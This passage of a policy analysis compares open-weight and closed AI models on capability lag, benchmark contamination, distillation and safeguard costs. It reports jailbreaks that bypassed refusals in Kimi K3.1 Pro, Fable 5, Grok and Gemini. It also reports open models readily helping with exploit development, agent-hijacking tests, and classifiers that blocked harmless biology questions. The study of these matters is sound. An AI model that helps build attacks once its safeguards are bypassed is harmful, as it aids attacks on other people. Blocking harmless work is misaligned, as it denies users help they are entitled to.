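Many of the companies that supply open-weight models have not signed the Accord. It refers to companies "training and deploying frontier models", and Crowell & Moring notes that far more companies deploy models than train them. Hosting providers such as Together AI and Fireworks sell access to Muse Spark Open but have not made the pledge. Microsoft offers the weights for download. Its chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Chinese developers of open models have not signed either.

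## How capable and how well safeguarded are the downloadable alternatives?

The best downloadable models in 2026 trailed the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months, depending on the task and on who measured. They are good enough for much of the work businesses pay for, though closed models keep a clear lead on the hardest tasks. Independent evaluators found that leading open-weight models refused far fewer dangerous requests than closed American ones. Some developers now test or reduce a model's hazardous abilities before they publish its weights, and researchers are working on safeguards that downloaders cannot easily remove.

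### Who publishes weights and on what terms

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, put Moonshot's Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 among the leaders in September, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). The French company Mistral ranked lower. DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Tencent and MiniMax also make widely used open models, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. In the United States, Meta, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia publish weights.

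Licences vary, sometimes within one company. The research group Epoch AI keeps a database that records whether a model's weights are public and whether the licence restricts their use.

| Developer | Recent open-weight model | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | Epoch AI lists the earlier K2.6 as unrestricted and K2 Thinking as restricted |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | MIT licence |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | Epoch AI lists the earlier V3.2 as unrestricted |
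| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 | Apache 2.0 for many smaller Qwen models |
| Mistral | Medium 3.5 | Modified MIT licence with a revenue carve-out |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open | Free for many developers, with limits on commercial use |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | Unrestricted |
| Google | Gemma 4 31B | Restricted use |

The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell a model. Mistral's revenue exception presumably requires larger companies to get a separate agreement. If this exception works like the limit on monthly users in Meta's Llama licences, Mistral would lose the EU's open-source exemption for that model.

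OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models closed. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before it released GPT-5. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many tests, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and GPT-5 scores 150.0. Alibaba publishes many Qwen models but has offered some of the largest, such as Qwen3-Max, only through an API. Moonshot and Z.ai publish their flagship models, sometimes a week or two after announcing them. Meta sold Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed service before it published the weights.

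This pattern roughly matches the pricing model's prediction that the leading developers will stay closed. OpenAI and Google can give away a weaker model without losing many sales of their best one.

### How large the capability lag is

Researchers measure the gap in months as the time between an open model's release and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of difficult benchmarks. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By June the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so the 3.4-month lag is not an estimate of how long an open model will need to match the best closed one.

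Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and GPT-5.5, released three days after K2.6, scored 158.2.

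These scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's range for K2.6, 148.4 to 159.3, is wider than the average gap and includes GPT-5.5's score. Some of that uncertainty probably affects all the models in the same direction, so their order is more reliable than the ranges suggest. Still, a one-month difference between two estimates means little.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only cyber abilities. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), it reported that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. One of its two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks, from exercises for people with little security experience to problems for experts with ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four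 months earlier, at all four difficulty levels.

The second kind of test was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack took 32 steps, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI considered this weaker evidence because it had fewer such simulations, and because a model with the necessary hacking skills may still stall from poor long-term planning. The simulated networks also had no defenders.

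AISI thought its results might slightly understate what open models can do, because it did not tune its set-up for them. It also warned that the lag might not stay the same. In April, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen, and no open model it tested had matched them. Later estimates support this warning. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an October analysis that placed GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind, roughly at the level closed models had reached before the April jump.

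The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, obtained similar results. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model about equal in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about equal in cyber ability to Opus 4.6.

In July the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's larger model, Kimi K3, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models had to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, while the leading US models reached 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The US models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

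Kimi K3 did better on the simulated company network, reaching step 17 on average and finishing the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The leading US models reached step 28.5 on average. Closed models have been improving so quickly that even a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in what a model can reliably do.

In the September 2026 edition of its recurring report, *The State of Open Source AI*, Mozilla estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. The estimate uses data from METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla calculated that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lead lets them complete tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5)). If a closed model manages 12-hour tasks, an open one released at the same time would manage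 tasks of about seven hours.

Mozilla also calculated that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That seems a weak basis for a forecast, because Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and Epoch AI's estimate of the overall lag rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Business Standard reports that Mozilla's measure of the gap on leading benchmarks fell from 8 percentage points in January 2024 to nearly zero in February 2025, and later rose to 3.3.

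Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The comparison also uses models running on hosted services. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a set-up of 64 or more specialised chips to run it. The best open model that fits on a single server scored about 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best one for a single chip scored about 23 points below. The lag is therefore longer than four months for a customer who wants to run a model privately. A customer who buys from a hosting provider avoids these hardware limits.

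Many customers do not seem to find the remaining gap decisive. In a Mozilla survey of about 1,400 developers, 17% named inadequate performance as a challenge with open models, while 27% named the cost of infrastructure. Open models lead in some areas, and Kimi K3 ranked first on a public leaderboard where developers compare web pages built by different models without knowing which model made which. But Fable 5 led K3 by 92 points on expert-graded professional work, which under the usual scoring formula means graders would prefer Fable 5's answer about 63% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of the items hidden in a very long text, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro found 41%.

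### Why benchmarks may flatter open models

A public benchmark's questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune a model for the tests that customers look at. The model then scores better on the benchmark than on new work. CAISI tested this possibility with PortBench, a private benchmark that it wrote itself, in which a model must rewrite a working program in another programming language. These are some of CAISI's results, in percent:

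| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competition questions (public) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software faults (public) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (private) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 36 on PortBench. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The mathematics and science tests are too easy to separate strong models. Contamination could explain why the gap is smaller on SWE-bench Verified, but PortBench may also be harder. Either way, a buyer with difficult work would notice the gap.

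*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares two sets of public and private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. A four-month lag on public tests would then mean seven or eight months on private ones. The private tests may overstate the gap, however, because people who run them often use outside hosting providers to keep their questions secret, and some of those providers may serve a degraded copy of the open model.

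The blogger thezvi's *On Kimi K3* estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind the closed frontier and guessed six, arguing that the model probably does better on benchmarks than in practical use. Moonshot ran all of its published tests at maximum effort, which usually takes many more tokens than its rivals use. Tests run by outsiders under identical conditions are more convincing. On one of these, a public test of work in a computer terminal, GLM-5.2 came within a point of Opus 4.7. Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.2 was about four points behind Opus 4.8.

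### How distillation ties open models to closed ones

Distillation could explain both why open developers catch up quickly and why their results are uneven. A distilled model learns from the closed model's answers, so it learns less about tasks the closed model refused or was never asked to do.

The evidence that particular models are distilled is mostly circumstantial. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry, a security company, suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Its developer, Z.ai, did not respond to a request for comment. thezvi thinks Moonshot distilled Claude models to make Kimi K3, but that this explains only part of its success. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model, and its size accounts for many of its gains.

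The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results at building attacks. That would make sense if the filters on closed services block most requests for help with such attacks, leaving few answers to copy. AISI and CAISI tested the American models with those filters switched off, so they measured an ability that the public could not have fully used.

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute are also consistent with distillation. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations and that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25, about 11 times as many, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scored 150.0. Kimi K2.5 came out more than five months after GPT-5, so better training methods could account for some of its efficiency.

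By the same estimates, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and gpt-oss-120b each took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 operations to train. That is below the 10^25 at which the EU presumes systemic risk and far below the 10^26 threshold in the three US state laws described earlier. Kimi K3 is much larger and may exceed the EU threshold.

If open developers depend heavily on distillation, a mandate that delays closed releases will also delay the open models distilled from them. Open models would then stay behind closed ones, and the capability gap would shrink less than one would expect from the extra burden on closed developers. An open developer that can make most of its progress independently would gain more from the delay.

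### What evaluators found when they tested safeguards

Because downloaders can remove a model's refusals, tests of an untouched copy show the most protection that the weights offer by themselves.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get round its refusals. But when CAISI asked it to develop working attacks step by step in 10 test cases, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the US models, but less often than other Chinese models.

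SaferAI, a non-profit, reported a sharper contrast. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks or its biology tasks that could serve both medicine and weapons, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. CAISI's and SaferAI's results for GLM-5.2 probably differ because the tasks did. GLM-5.2 seems to recognize a plainly stated bad intention but not a dangerous task without one.

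Other open models also gave little resistance. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's cyber tasks, mostly when it had to analyze finished software, but asking again got past this. AISI said that safeguards largely did not impede its tests of recent open models. Kimi K3 helped develop attacks and carry them out on the simulated network. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% once they had bypassed its refusals.

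Closed models' safeguards also fail. Far.ai, the non-profit group that tested K3.1 Pro, found hundreds of methods that each worked across many kinds of request to defeat the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *A Safety Report*, a group from Fudan University and other institutions gave GPT-5.2 an average safety score of 91.59% and Gemini 3 Pro 88.06%.

The evaluations concentrate on Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and it is much less clear how often Alibaba's Qwen models refuse. This gap matters because companies such as Airbnb use Qwen.

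The results also come from weights run on a tester's own servers, whereas many customers buy access from a hosting provider or the developer. CAISI warned that tests of those services might give different results, especially for safeguards. A host may add its own filters. The third link in the chain, that open models have weaker safeguards in the form customers use, is therefore well supported for people who download the weights but only likely for everyone else.

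GLM-5.2 did better at resisting agent hijacking, in which an AI agent obeys instructions hidden in an email or document it reads. None of the 31 publicly available attacks that CAISI tried succeeded against it. It also withstood more rounds of purpose-built attacks than the other open models CAISI tested, though fewer than the American closed models. Z.ai seems to have done more about hijacking than about refusals, perhaps because buyers gain more from protection against hijacking than from refusals that protect other people.

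Defenders also benefit when a model rarely refuses, as Hugging Face's investigators did when they used GLM-5.2 after the July break-in. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Papadatos's argument is stronger for a hospital than for Hugging Face, which has engineers who can run and adapt a large model during an attack.

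### Safety frameworks and careful releases

Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web, but it has since helped write the risk-management framework for open models by Tse and colleagues. Meta has its own framework, but Özcan and colleagues point out that the company gave no public assessment of its most advanced Llama models against that framework when it released them in 2025. At that time Mistral offered only a framework for filtering users' inputs, although it later signed the EU's Code of Practice. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models similar in ability to gpt-oss within weeks of its release, but without evaluations comparable to OpenAI's, according to Transformer.

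Graham Webster of Stanford University told TechCrunch that Chinese developers work under AI regulations, but that those rules deal more with political content and social stability than with catastrophic cyber or biological misuse. A Chinese developer could comply fully with them and still publish a model that helps with exploit development.

Z.ai took more care with its next model, GLM-5.3. In August it announced that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test it and improve its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register for access to their most capable hacking models, whereas Z.ai's restriction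 ended after two weeks.

The delay gave Z.ai's vetted security partners a head start, but the published model kept its abilities. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users, a normal gap in open-source software. Two weeks of early access does not protect users from attacks on flaws that appear later.

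Moonshot tried to make the model itself less dangerous. When it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the exercises used in later training, while keeping general coding skills. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This marginal-risk standard allows the company to publish a dangerous ability if some other model already has more of it, so the limit rises as closed models improve.

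K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the reduction in hacking ability. K3.1 Pro still beat Kimi K3, so Moonshot slowed the growth of that ability but did not reverse it. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified the figures. Maier (2026) noted in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the weights were not yet available when Moonshot announced the results.

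### Safeguards meant to last

Some researchers are trying to keep dangerous abilities out of the weights altogether, most simply by filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch without texts on hazardous biology, then tried to teach them the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods applied after training. Filtering did not measurably reduce their other abilities.

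The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool, so someone who already has the relevant papers could ask a filtered model to explain them. A determined and well-funded group could also train the filtered models for longer than the researchers did. The tested models are tiny compared with Kimi K3, so it is uncertain how well the results would hold for a model that can work out missing steps by reasoning.

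Filtering probably suits biology better than cybersecurity. Much of what makes a model dangerous in biology is specialised knowledge from a limited set of texts, while attacking software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it. Moonshot's results fit this, since its model lost fewer than ten points and kept most of its hacking ability. The model may also have kept that ability because of how it was built. Maier describes K3.1 Pro as having the same base as K3 and differing mainly in later training. If so, Moonshot could not filter out what the base had already learned.

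Modular training would let a developer avoid choosing between a filtered model and a complete one. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud and colleagues described a way to direct what a network learns from selected material into one part of the network, which developers can then delete. A developer could sell the complete model to vetted laboratories and publish a copy without the dangerous part. The method depends on correctly labelling enough of the dangerous material beforehand, and the published copy would still be vulnerable, as filtered models are, to users supplying the missing information themselves.

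Researchers have also tried to erase knowledge from finished models or build models that resist tampering. Transformer reports that critics say these methods either damage useful abilities or fail against a determined user, but its contributors think it is too early to dismiss them.

Other developers offer safeguards that are separate from the model's weights. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in ordinary language. Mistral claims the classifier matches models seven times its size. A bank or hosting provider could run it alongside any open model to recover some of a closed service's protection, but someone who wants help with an attack would leave it off.

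## What penalty remains for closed developers when open models stay exempt?

For most customers, the remaining penalty looks small. Anthropic's latest filter against weapons misuse seems to add about 1% to the cost of running a model, and it interrupts roughly one ordinary request in 2,000. An American closed model can cost up to 30 times as much as a Chinese open-weight one, but most of that gap probably has little to do with safety. The penalty can be large for security teams and biologists, because the filters on the strongest closed models stop or divert much of their work. Closed developers chose most of those filters themselves, so existing mandates explain only part of the resulting lost sales.

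### What filters cost to run

A classifier uses computing power on every request it screens. If a law requires the classifier, the cost of that computing power is part of k, the compliance cost per unit in the pricing model. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) protected one of Anthropic's Claude models with one classifier for users' requests and another for the replies. Together they added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model, which would add $0.71 to the $3 running cost in the earlier example.

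*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that filters with 3.5% of the computation the previous generation needed. It screens all traffic with a probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal calculations as it generates text. The model has already done those calculations, so the probe adds almost no computation. The system passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, then uses a weighted average of the probe and classifier scores to decide whether to block the reply.

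Taking 3.5% of 23.7% gives about 0.8%, or between two and three cents on a $3 running cost. This figure is rough because the older system in the 2026 comparison was not identical to the 2025 system. The saving does not seem to have weakened the protection. Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to break the new system and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, roughly a quarter of the older system's rate.

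This filter covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer that also screens for cyberattacks needs more classifiers, though probes should keep the extra cost low. Hosting providers could also use probes on open-weight models, since anyone with the weights can read a model's internal calculations. So running costs alone would not explain why a provider left such a filter off.

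### How often filters block legitimate work

The 2025 classifiers made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of conversations, or 19 in a sample of 5,000 from Anthropic's chat application. Cunningham and colleagues ran their newer system in the background on a month of real traffic and found that it would have refused 0.05% of queries. Much of this apparent improvement is probably due to different measurement methods, because the older design refused only 0.073% in their own comparison. Some of the refusals will have been correct.

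Refusals affect some users more than others. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did, which matters to a chemist but hardly to someone drafting emails.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is a more extreme case. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to trusted partners because of its hacking ability. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to catch many requests it believed were harmless, so fewer dangerous ones would get through. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the model also launched with almost all biology queries blocked. When a classifier blocks a request, a weaker Claude model usually answers instead. In the first days, even the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch, according to Understanding AI's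 *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*.

The software vendor Kilo reports that Anthropic said under 5% of sessions were affected when it launched the model. In August, Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier's rules and cut biology-related diversions by about 85%. But Fable 5 still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that people cannot yet use it for professional biology research or drug development.

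Buyers get worse results because of these diversions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that in independent tests the safeguards cut Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%, dropping it from second place to 94th. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks the safeguards sent to it, for an overall rate of 22.0%.

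Those three rates imply that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam. If Fable 5 would have done as well on the diverted tasks as on the others, the safeguards lowered its score by only 0.8 points. The same safeguards therefore severely reduced its performance on one kind of work but barely changed it on another.

Customers can avoid many of these interruptions by choosing a less capable closed model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says most requests to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 do not trigger a switch.

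### What a delay costs

Safety work can also shorten a closed developer's lead over rivals. Anthropic estimates that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months. It instead released the model with a crude biology filter, accepting more refusals (a higher r in the pricing model) to keep more of its lead (g).

The US government's ban on foreign users of Fable 5 took effect on 12 June, three days after the model's launch. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so all customers lost access for 19 days, until 1 July.

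*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says it then gave the same material to weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and they found the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic's tests are right, the government's order kept a closed model off the market for an ability that customers could get from an open-weight developer.

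Nineteen days is about a sixth of a four-month capability lead, the low end of the 2026 estimates. A 30-day review like the one in the voluntary federal framework would use up about a quarter of that lead, or less if the developer ran its own final tests at the same time. Delaying every closed model by 30 days would shorten the lead by 30 days in total, unless waiting also slowed work on the next model.

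The lead may also have grown since the summer. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting out chips in Asia and American developers have improved their defences against distillation. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47, though a recent change in method accounts for some of the gap. A 30-day wait would use up about a ninth of a nine-month lead.

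Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that the American lead over China limits how far American companies can deliberately slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Qian thinks fear of losing a race to China influences the debate more than the measured gap does. If that is right, a month's delay may remain politically damaging even when it does little commercial harm.

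### Which costs the law imposes

None of the three state laws requires a filter. The EU does require developers to mitigate systemic risks, but lets them choose how. Anthropic chose its own biology filter, so repealing the mandates would not necessarily make Fable 5 easier for biologists to use.

Before the government lifted the export controls, Anthropic worked with officials to train a new cyber classifier. In more than 99% of cases, it blocks the technique that Amazon found, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. No statute required the classifier, though Anthropic could hardly have refused while its best model was off the market.

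In the month before the launch, Anthropic also moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards. It has promised to supply technical staff and computing power for government testing, and to monitor reports of new ways around its safeguards 24 hours a day. It made these commitments voluntarily and gives no costs for any of this.

The costs that a mandate clearly imposes are harder to estimate, because some requirements, such as the Illinois audits, have not started. Suppose audits, reports and registration together cost a company $10 million a year. That would be about 2% of revenue for a developer just above the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold and 0.2% for one with revenue of $5 billion.

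| Cost | Best evidence so far | Law or choice | Pricing term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a filter | About 0.8% of running costs for a weapons filter | Mostly choice, though EU duties may require something similar | k |
| Blocked or diverted requests | 0.05% of ordinary queries for a weapons filter; under 5% of Fable 5 sessions at launch | Mostly choice; the government pressed for the stricter cyber filter | r |
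| Safeguards staff | Anthropic doubled its team before Fable 5 and disclosed no cost | Choice | Fixed cost |
| Reports, frameworks and audits | Illinois audits begin in 2028 | Law | Fixed cost |
| Lost time | Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days | Government order | g |

### How much work has moved to open models

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China published their report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November 2026. They had spent seven months collecting documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, and consulting federal agencies, AI developers and academics.

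In August 2026, 60% of the tokens Americans requested through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Uren (2026), who summarized the report for Lawfare, adds that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an API.

The 60% figure covers one marketplace. The committees warn that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because companies can run the weights on their own infrastructure. Airbnb, for example, runs its customized Qwen models on the infrastructure of US-based service providers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). One assistant built on these models handles about 80,000 guest and host interactions a day.

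Router data also exclude most purchases of closed models. Anthropic sells Fable 5 through its own applications and platform and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and purchases made there don't appear in OpenRouter's figures. Router users have already chosen to compare models, so they are probably more willing than most customers to switch. The open-weight share of all American AI use could be higher or lower than 60%.

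A share of tokens is also very different from a share of spending. If Americans send 60% of their tokens to open models and 40% to closed ones, the split in spending depends on the average difference in price:

| Closed price as a multiple of open price | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 30 | 5% |

The thirtyfold gap is the largest the committees found, so the true average is probably lower. Even at a fivefold gap, closed developers would still take about three-quarters of the money. Their sales can also grow while their share falls. If total use doubled while the closed share of tokens dropped from 60% to 40%, closed developers would process a third more tokens. Rising revenue would therefore not rule out losses to open models, because closed developers might have grown faster without them.

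### Why companies switched

Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere told the committees that they choose models for performance, cost, response time and flexibility. The committees call cost a "major part" of the appeal. Jones (2026) reports in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* that Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, has called Qwen "fast and cheap".

Flexibility is the most ambiguous of the four criteria. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open ones "full flexibility". In principle, full flexibility includes removing refusals, but Airbnb has little need to do that to answer questions about holiday rentals. A filter that flagged 0.05% of Airbnb's 80,000 daily interactions would affect 40 of them, and a filter against weapons misuse would probably flag far fewer.

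DoorDash told the committees that it treats the model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks that nobody has altered the model files, and uses several overlapping guardrails. These added protections cost money, so an open model costs DoorDash more than its hosted price. In the pricing model, this raises p for any buyer who has to build protections that a closed developer would have supplied.

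Customers also consider who controls the models they use. In a July letter to DoorDash, the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee acknowledged that companies may want alternatives to a few closed developers. Depending on Chinese developers has risks too. Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX, which bought Anysphere in August, develops its own Grok models, so it may have other reasons to drop the Chinese models.

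The low prices may not last. The committees found that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses with help from state investment funds and subsidized computing power. New licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If these developers raise their prices or the subsidies end, p will rise and closed developers will be able to charge more, whether or not safety law changes.

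The subsidies also suggest that safety rules cause little of the price gap. Suppose a closed model costs $15 per million tokens and an open one costs $0.50. If safety rules added $0.75 to the closed price, abolishing the rules would cut that price to $14.25, still 28.5 times the open price.

Prices are not enough to measure the effect of refusals. A customer who pays $15 for a closed model when the open model costs $0.50 must value the closed model at least $14.50 more, even after allowing for its refusals. A customer who switches to the open model values the difference at less than $14.50. These choices put a limit on g − r, the closed model's quality advantage minus the loss from refusals, but they don't show whether a customer left because the closed model was not much better (a low g) or because it refused too much (a high r).

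### When refusals decided the choice

After the July break-in at Hugging Face, its investigators had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, including real attack commands and malicious code, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The closed models they tried first blocked the requests, so they ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on the company's own servers and finished in hours what would normally take days.

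Hugging Face did not name the closed models. Fortune (2026) described an unnamed model from a leading American AI company, while DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies Claude Opus and Fable. If Opus also blocked the work, diverting requests from Fable to Opus would not have helped. A lower price would not have helped either, because Hugging Face had tried the closed models first.

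Hugging Face had a second reason to use GLM-5.2, because running the model on its own servers kept the attackers' data, including stolen credentials, inside the company. A security team might choose an open model for that reason alone, even if filters were not an issue. Hugging Face also hosts open models, so it has a commercial interest in their reputation. It switched for one urgent job, and it wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

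CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports fears that restrictions on cybersecurity work could drive customers to Chinese models. GLM-5.2 had quickly climbed OpenRouter's usage charts since its launch in June, but it also offered near-frontier coding at a lower price, so its popularity cannot show how many users wanted fewer refusals.

OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to its trusted access program, which gives vetted organizations access to more of its models' cyber abilities. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program applies looser biology safeguards to verified professionals. Programs like these lower r for the customers with the strongest reason to leave, while the public filter stays in place. They work less well in an emergency, when a company may have no time to apply, and Hugging Face advises others to set up a suitable model on their own servers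 in advance.

### The residual penalty for different buyers

Measured safeguard costs are much smaller than the $1.50 a unit assumed in the original pricing example. For a buyer whose requests rarely trigger a filter, the evidence suggests a cost of about $0.03 a unit. A closed developer with a $2 lead would then earn $0.97 a unit with safeguards and $1 without them, before fixed costs such as audits. In the original example, it lost $0.50 a unit with safeguards.

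Buyers with more sensitive work face much larger costs. In the next table, the open model's price stays at $2, the best closed model has a $6 lead, and the weaker closed model, which answers diverted requests, has a $3 lead. The dollar amounts are invented, but the shares of affected requests for the first two buyers come from Anthropic's figures.

| Buyer | Requests affected | What happens to them | r | Highest price the developer can charge |
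|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service team | 0.05% | The filter blocks them and the buyer uses an open model | Less than $0.01 | Nearly $8 |
| Software team | 5% | The weaker closed model answers | $0.15 | $7.85 |
| Drug-discovery laboratory | Nearly all | The weaker closed model answers | $3 | $5 |
| Security team analyzing an attack | Nearly all | The filter blocks them | $6 | $2 |

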